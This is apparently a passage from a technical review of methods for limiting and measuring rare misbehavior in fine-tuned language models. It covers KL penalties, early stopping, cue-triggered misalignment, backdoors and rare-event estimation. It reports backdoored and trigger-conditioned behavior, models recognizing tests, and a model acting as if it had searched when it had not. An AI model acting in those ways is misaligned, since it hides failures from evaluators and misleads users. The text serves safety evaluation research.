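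Restricting the penalty to particular tokens serves the same purpose. Wang and colleagues found that a uniform KL penalty failed to protect refusals when it was weak and held back the new task when it was strong, so they applied theirs only to tokens associated with safety. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) used 50 such tokens to pull a model toward a copy that refuses more readily. Harmful responses fell from 4.6% to 1.5% on average for Qwen2.5-7B, with little change in general ability, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. A sum over 50 tokens is not a divergence, since it can be negative, and a small value guarantees nothing about the tokens it leaves out.

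### Stopping early and penalizing early

If misalignment appears later than the intended skill, a developer can avoid much of it by training less. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their copies in each of two runs. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment had reached 93% of the final task performance on average. One DeepSeek run reached that level at step 8 of 40. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints weren't available, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

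Shorter training and smaller steps presumably also mean less divergence from the original model, but Schreiber and Goldstein measured behavior rather than KL divergence, so this is an inference. Their criterion can also miss changes in rare behavior. Each evaluation used 720 responses, and a difference too small to be statistically significant in that sample could still matter in deployment. Under adversarial prompts, one of the early-stopped models behaved much like the fully trained version.

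*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. None of the 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model and one dataset gave better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible, because a model stopped early can write insecure code almost as well as the final one and still have a higher loss. But they support different conclusions about whether the last part of training is worth giving up.

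Timing also matters for a KL penalty, according to work on subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, although the data appear unrelated to the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to love owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) added an old-weighted KL penalty on the training examples, kept it strong for the first of three passes over the data and then let it fade to zero. With number lists, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. With worked mathematics problems, it reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and accuracy on new problems rose by 22.2 points instead of 23.0.

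In another experiment, the teacher wrote its mathematical reasoning in French. The researchers tested a small student with English prompts:

| KL penalty | Replies in French, averaged over training | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
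| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Applying the penalty only during the first pass kept most of the mathematics and almost none of the French. Yanagisawa and colleagues conclude that a penalty works better before a trait has formed than after. The accuracy figures support this. The French figures are weaker evidence because they are averages over all of training, including the two passes before the late penalty began. They may therefore overstate how much French remained at the end. Early stopping didn't prevent the transfer of animal preferences, although it worked against emergent misalignment.

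As in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the penalty changed behavior on prompts it didn't cover. It was applied to lists of numbers, while the behavior concerned animals. The results give trait probabilities and accuracies by penalty strength, not by measured divergence. Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to transmit misalignment this way but couldn't do it reliably, so their experiments provide no evidence that the schedule protects safety.

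### Behavior tied to a cue

General questions can miss a change that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on a mix of narrow misaligned data and ordinary, harmless data. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in nearly every mixture they tried. When the prompt resembled the misaligned training data, the rate in one of those mixtures was 22.3%. Some of the prompts that triggered misaligned answers were harmless requests that shared only a format or a few words with the training data.

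Training on harmless data afterwards reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. With the largest amount of harmless data, they almost disappeared on standard questions, but prompts with the cue still produced them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. The 5% of ordinary data in the defense by Kaczér and colleagues might similarly leave some misbehavior that standard questions don't reveal. They tested the defense with eight general questions in three formats, so their low rates don't rule out misbehavior in other contexts.

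Dubiński and colleagues report rates of behavior, from which the event formula gives a minimum divergence. If the original model misbehaved on 0.1% of prompts with the cue, a rise to 22.3% requires a divergence of at least about 1 nat on those prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, this adds about 0.001 nats to the average divergence. The study's closest measure to a divergence is how improbable the training data were under the original model. In two models, less probable data led to more misalignment when the cue was present. Training GPT-4.1 on its own outputs instead of another model's roughly halved the rate, from 21.6% to 11.6%, though the same change didn't help Qwen3-32B.

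Harmless data can even create the dependence on a cue. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that data with little effect on their own could produce a hidden behavior once they added similar but clean examples. In one harmless case, a model learned to answer in German in 72% of responses to prompts with a certain cue, and never on the control prompts. Without the clean examples, it never answered in German. In another experiment, the clean examples raised misaligned answers under the cue from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal prompt stayed the same. They propose that the model learns the link from the contrast between examples. If every example contains the cue, the model can learn the trait without connecting it to the cue, but adding clean examples without the cue trains it to make that connection.

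Clarke and colleagues mostly used the original model's own answers as clean examples. Training on such answers amounts to an old-weighted KL penalty on prompts without the cue. A penalty computed only on ordinary prompts might therefore tie a bad behavior to a cue instead of preventing it, even as the average KL on those prompts stayed small. This is an inference, since they report behavior rates and didn't test an explicit penalty. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect by itself, so a penalty on very different prompts may be less risky than one on near copies of the fine-tuning task.

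A penalty that also covers the examples containing the cue would counteract the change in behavior on those examples. This is a reason to prefer the version that Kaczér and colleagues computed on the fine-tuning data, even though it hinders learning. The penalty works only if the reference model already behaves safely. Kaczér and colleagues describe work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which behavior tied to a trigger survived later safety training. A KL penalty toward a model with such a behavior would help preserve it.

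## Estimating behavior on rare inputs directly

A model can misbehave whenever a rare cue appears and still have a small average KL, so a developer may prefer to measure the misbehavior itself. The simplest way is to run the model on many prompts and count the failures. If n independent tests produce none, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

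Measuring rare failures takes many tests. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, but a test of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly find no failures. That result would also be consistent with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. Comparing two policies takes even more tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a one-in-a-million failure has become twice as common, the developer would need to test each policy about 24 million times.

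### Replaying real conversations

The 3/n bound holds only for the distribution of prompts that the developer sampled. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore started from real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

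Of the 20 kinds of misbehavior tracked, 11 changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across several releases, forecasts from replayed conversations were right about the direction of such changes 84% of the time, and most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce. But averaged over all 20 kinds, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change.

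Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of conversations, or 30,000 in a billion. They note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million (the chance that it would is about 10%). Old conversations may also not show what a model does with tools its predecessor didn't have.

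### Rare responses to a known prompt

If the developer already knows which request is dangerous, only the harmful response is rare, and there are better methods than repeated sampling. But repeated sampling does show how much a single test can miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always wrote its most likely token. When 10,000 random responses were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

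Their more efficient method is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it complies more often, draw k responses y₁, …, y_k from this unsafe version q, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{q(y_i|x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version complies half the time, and each compliant response is 5,000 times as likely under it as under the real model. If we draw 500 responses from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each counts as 1/5,000, and dividing their total by 500 gives an estimate of 0.0001. If we drew 500 responses from the real model instead, we would have only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful ones.

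The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But direct sampling used 10,000 responses per request, so it can't confirm probabilities far below 0.0001, and some reported values are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The method also underestimates the risk if the unsafe version rarely writes some kind of harmful response that the real model does write.

Harmless changes of wording had a large effect on the estimates. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst of 25 rewordings. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts. The earlier bound on the maximum divergence in terms of the average assumed that behavior changes smoothly from prompt to prompt. This result is only indirect evidence against that assumption, because it concerns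 a single model and the assumption concerns the difference between two policies.

### Breaking a small probability into steps

When the input is rare as well, the developer has to search over prompts without losing track of how probable they are. Multilevel methods do this by writing one tiny probability as a product of larger ones. They need a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If failure means a score of at least τ, and L₁ < L₂ < … are lower thresholds, then

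$$P(\text{score}\ge\tau) = P(\text{score}\ge L_1)\; P(\text{score}\ge L_2 \mid \text{score}\ge L_1)\cdots P(\text{score}\ge\tau \mid \text{score}\ge L_{m-1})$$

A typical procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random, run the model on each and score the responses.
2. Set L₁ at the score that the top 10% reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that remain. Reject any change that takes the score below L₁, and accept the others at rates that preserve the original relative probabilities of prompts. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again, now typical of those that reach L₁.
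4. Set L₂ at the top 10% of the new scores, and repeat until at least 10% of the prompts reach τ.
5. Multiply the shares together.

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event takes six levels of 10% each. With 1,000 prompts at the first level and 900 new ones at each later level, the method takes 5,500 runs of the model. If the samples at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 18.5 million prompts to match it. The real error is larger because the altered prompts resemble the ones they came from.

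*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to models that the tester can only query, using a method called RareTrap. One of its two target behaviors is writing at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the top tenth of random prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. A tenth of prompts like those led to at least 1,719 tokens, a tenth of the next group to at least 8,118, and 33.5% of the last group to at least 20,000. Multiplying the four fractions gives an estimated probability of 0.000335 that a random prompt leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate took 3,700 runs. With 3,700 random prompts, the developer would expect about one such response.

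Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On prompts from the same source, the open models' probability of writing 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's was 1.3%. They checked their estimates against direct sampling for four combinations of model and behavior, with five runs each, and the average estimate was always within the 95% interval. They don't claim that their estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities.

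The prompts are a bigger limitation than the arithmetic. To create a searchable distribution, the method turns random numbers into strings of 40 tokens using a second model's vocabulary, which produces unreadable mixtures of scripts. Changing the second model lowered the estimate for one Nemotron model from 54.5% to 0.93%. The estimates therefore don't measure how often users would see the behavior, though they can be used to compare models that receive the same strings.

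### How accurate the estimators are at one in a billion

Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) tested estimators on much rarer events. It used a benchmark from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which the event is that a particular token becomes the model's top choice after a random input. The models are transformers with one, two or four layers, small enough to run each on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) and obtain reference values for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁹, the event occurs only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference value has a standard error of almost 50%.

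Two older methods, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling over input text. For the rarest tokens, they often found no input that produced the token and so estimated zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the network's internal activations into parts and recombines them as if the parts were independent. It avoids zeros but overestimates, most of all for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's multilevel method also works on activations and uses the target token's lead over the most likely other token as its score.

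The table gives each method's average error for the one-, two- and four-layer models. Lower is better, and the two columns use different scales:

| Method | Over- and underestimates penalized about equally | Underestimates penalized more |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| ITGIS | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
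| MHIS | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

The multilevel method is the most accurate if overestimates and underestimates matter equally, though only narrowly for the two-layer model. A safety team would usually worry more about underestimates, in which case QLD's tendency to overestimate is an advantage. QLD is also 300 to 400 times faster.

Neither method is precise for an individual token. Depending on the setting, the multilevel estimates were typically off by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, and QLD's spread was between 4 and about 60. Repeating a run barely reveals these errors, because five runs on the same token agreed closely even when all of them were far from the true value. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the variance. Parulekar and Liu trace some of the worst underestimates to their simplified model of how activations are distributed. They haven't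 tested whether these results hold for large models or natural prompts.

### Comparing two successive models

A developer can compare an old and a new policy by estimating the probability of the same rare event under each, keeping the prompts, the score and the threshold fixed. For a known prompt, this takes little compute with importance sampling, because the developer can reuse the same responses from one unsafe model for both policies and weight them differently for each. Part of the sampling noise then cancels in the comparison.

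Systematic errors in the two estimates may not cancel. If each estimate were typically off by a factor of 10, independently of the other, the developer could be confident that an apparent change was real only if it exceeded about 600-fold. Errors for two nearly identical policies are probably similar, which would make much smaller changes detectable, but the benchmark contains no such pairs.

A developer can also search for the prompts on which the two policies differ most, without naming a harmful behavior in advance. Each prompt would be scored by the estimated KL between the two policies' responses. A multilevel search could then estimate the share of prompts above 1 nat. An average of 0.01 nats allows that share to be as high as 1%, but the estimate might be far lower. On every prompt with a new-weighted KL below 1 nat, a behavior with a probability of one in a million under the old policy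 can't exceed 9.5% under the new one.

Such a search would miss the toxic-gas assistant's tenfold rise in compliance because that rise barely increases the KL. The search also needs scores that rise gradually as prompts get closer to the trigger. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one exact phrase, a prompt with half of the phrase may score no higher than any other, so the search has no signal to follow. In that case, an estimate of zero is not evidence that the model is safe. Jones and colleagues add that an optimizer can search the wrong kind of input, stop short of the worst case, or find failures too rare to matter in use.

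Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who controls a model's training can change its behavior on secretly chosen inputs so that nobody can feasibly tell it from an unchanged model by querying it. That result is about deliberate tampering, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to hide a change so well. Filters that limit probability ratios on each prompt avoid the problem because nobody has to find the inputs where behavior changed.

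### Training against rare bad responses

Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to removing rare failures because it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces one, which happens less often as the model improves. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) therefore train a second model to write low-reward responses that the original model might plausibly give. Their method, RePULSe, lowers the original model's probability of those responses while normal training continues.

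The first test of RePULSe used one prompt with responses of at most two tokens, so the total probability of a list of offensive words could be calculated exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

Two larger experiments included a KL penalty toward the original model, with a coefficient β of 0.2 for a 135-million-parameter model and 2 for a one-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues compared the average return (reward minus penalty) with the share of responses that scored below a very low threshold. For the larger model, RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between the two than standard training did. For the smaller model, it did so only where bad responses were already relatively rare. An automated attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt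 also seemed to succeed less often, but Zhao and colleagues tried it on only ten prompts.

If the optimal policy under the penalty gives a bad response with probability p, then in principle eliminating that response while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses fixed should lower the return by only about βp. At β = 2 and p = 1%, that is 0.02 points on a reward scale from roughly −10 to 10. The trade-off in practice presumably arises because updates against bad responses also disturb good ones.

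RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, so it was given half as many updates to make the comparison fair. This did little harm under strong penalties, where training had nearly converged. With weaker penalties, RePULSe did much worse than standard training that made twice as many passes over the data. Developers of reasoning models often use a very small penalty or none. The evaluations, which used 10,000 responses per run for the larger model, were also too small to show what happened to one-in-a-million responses. Zhao and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to a model that already behaves well, because the second model then has few bad responses to learn from.
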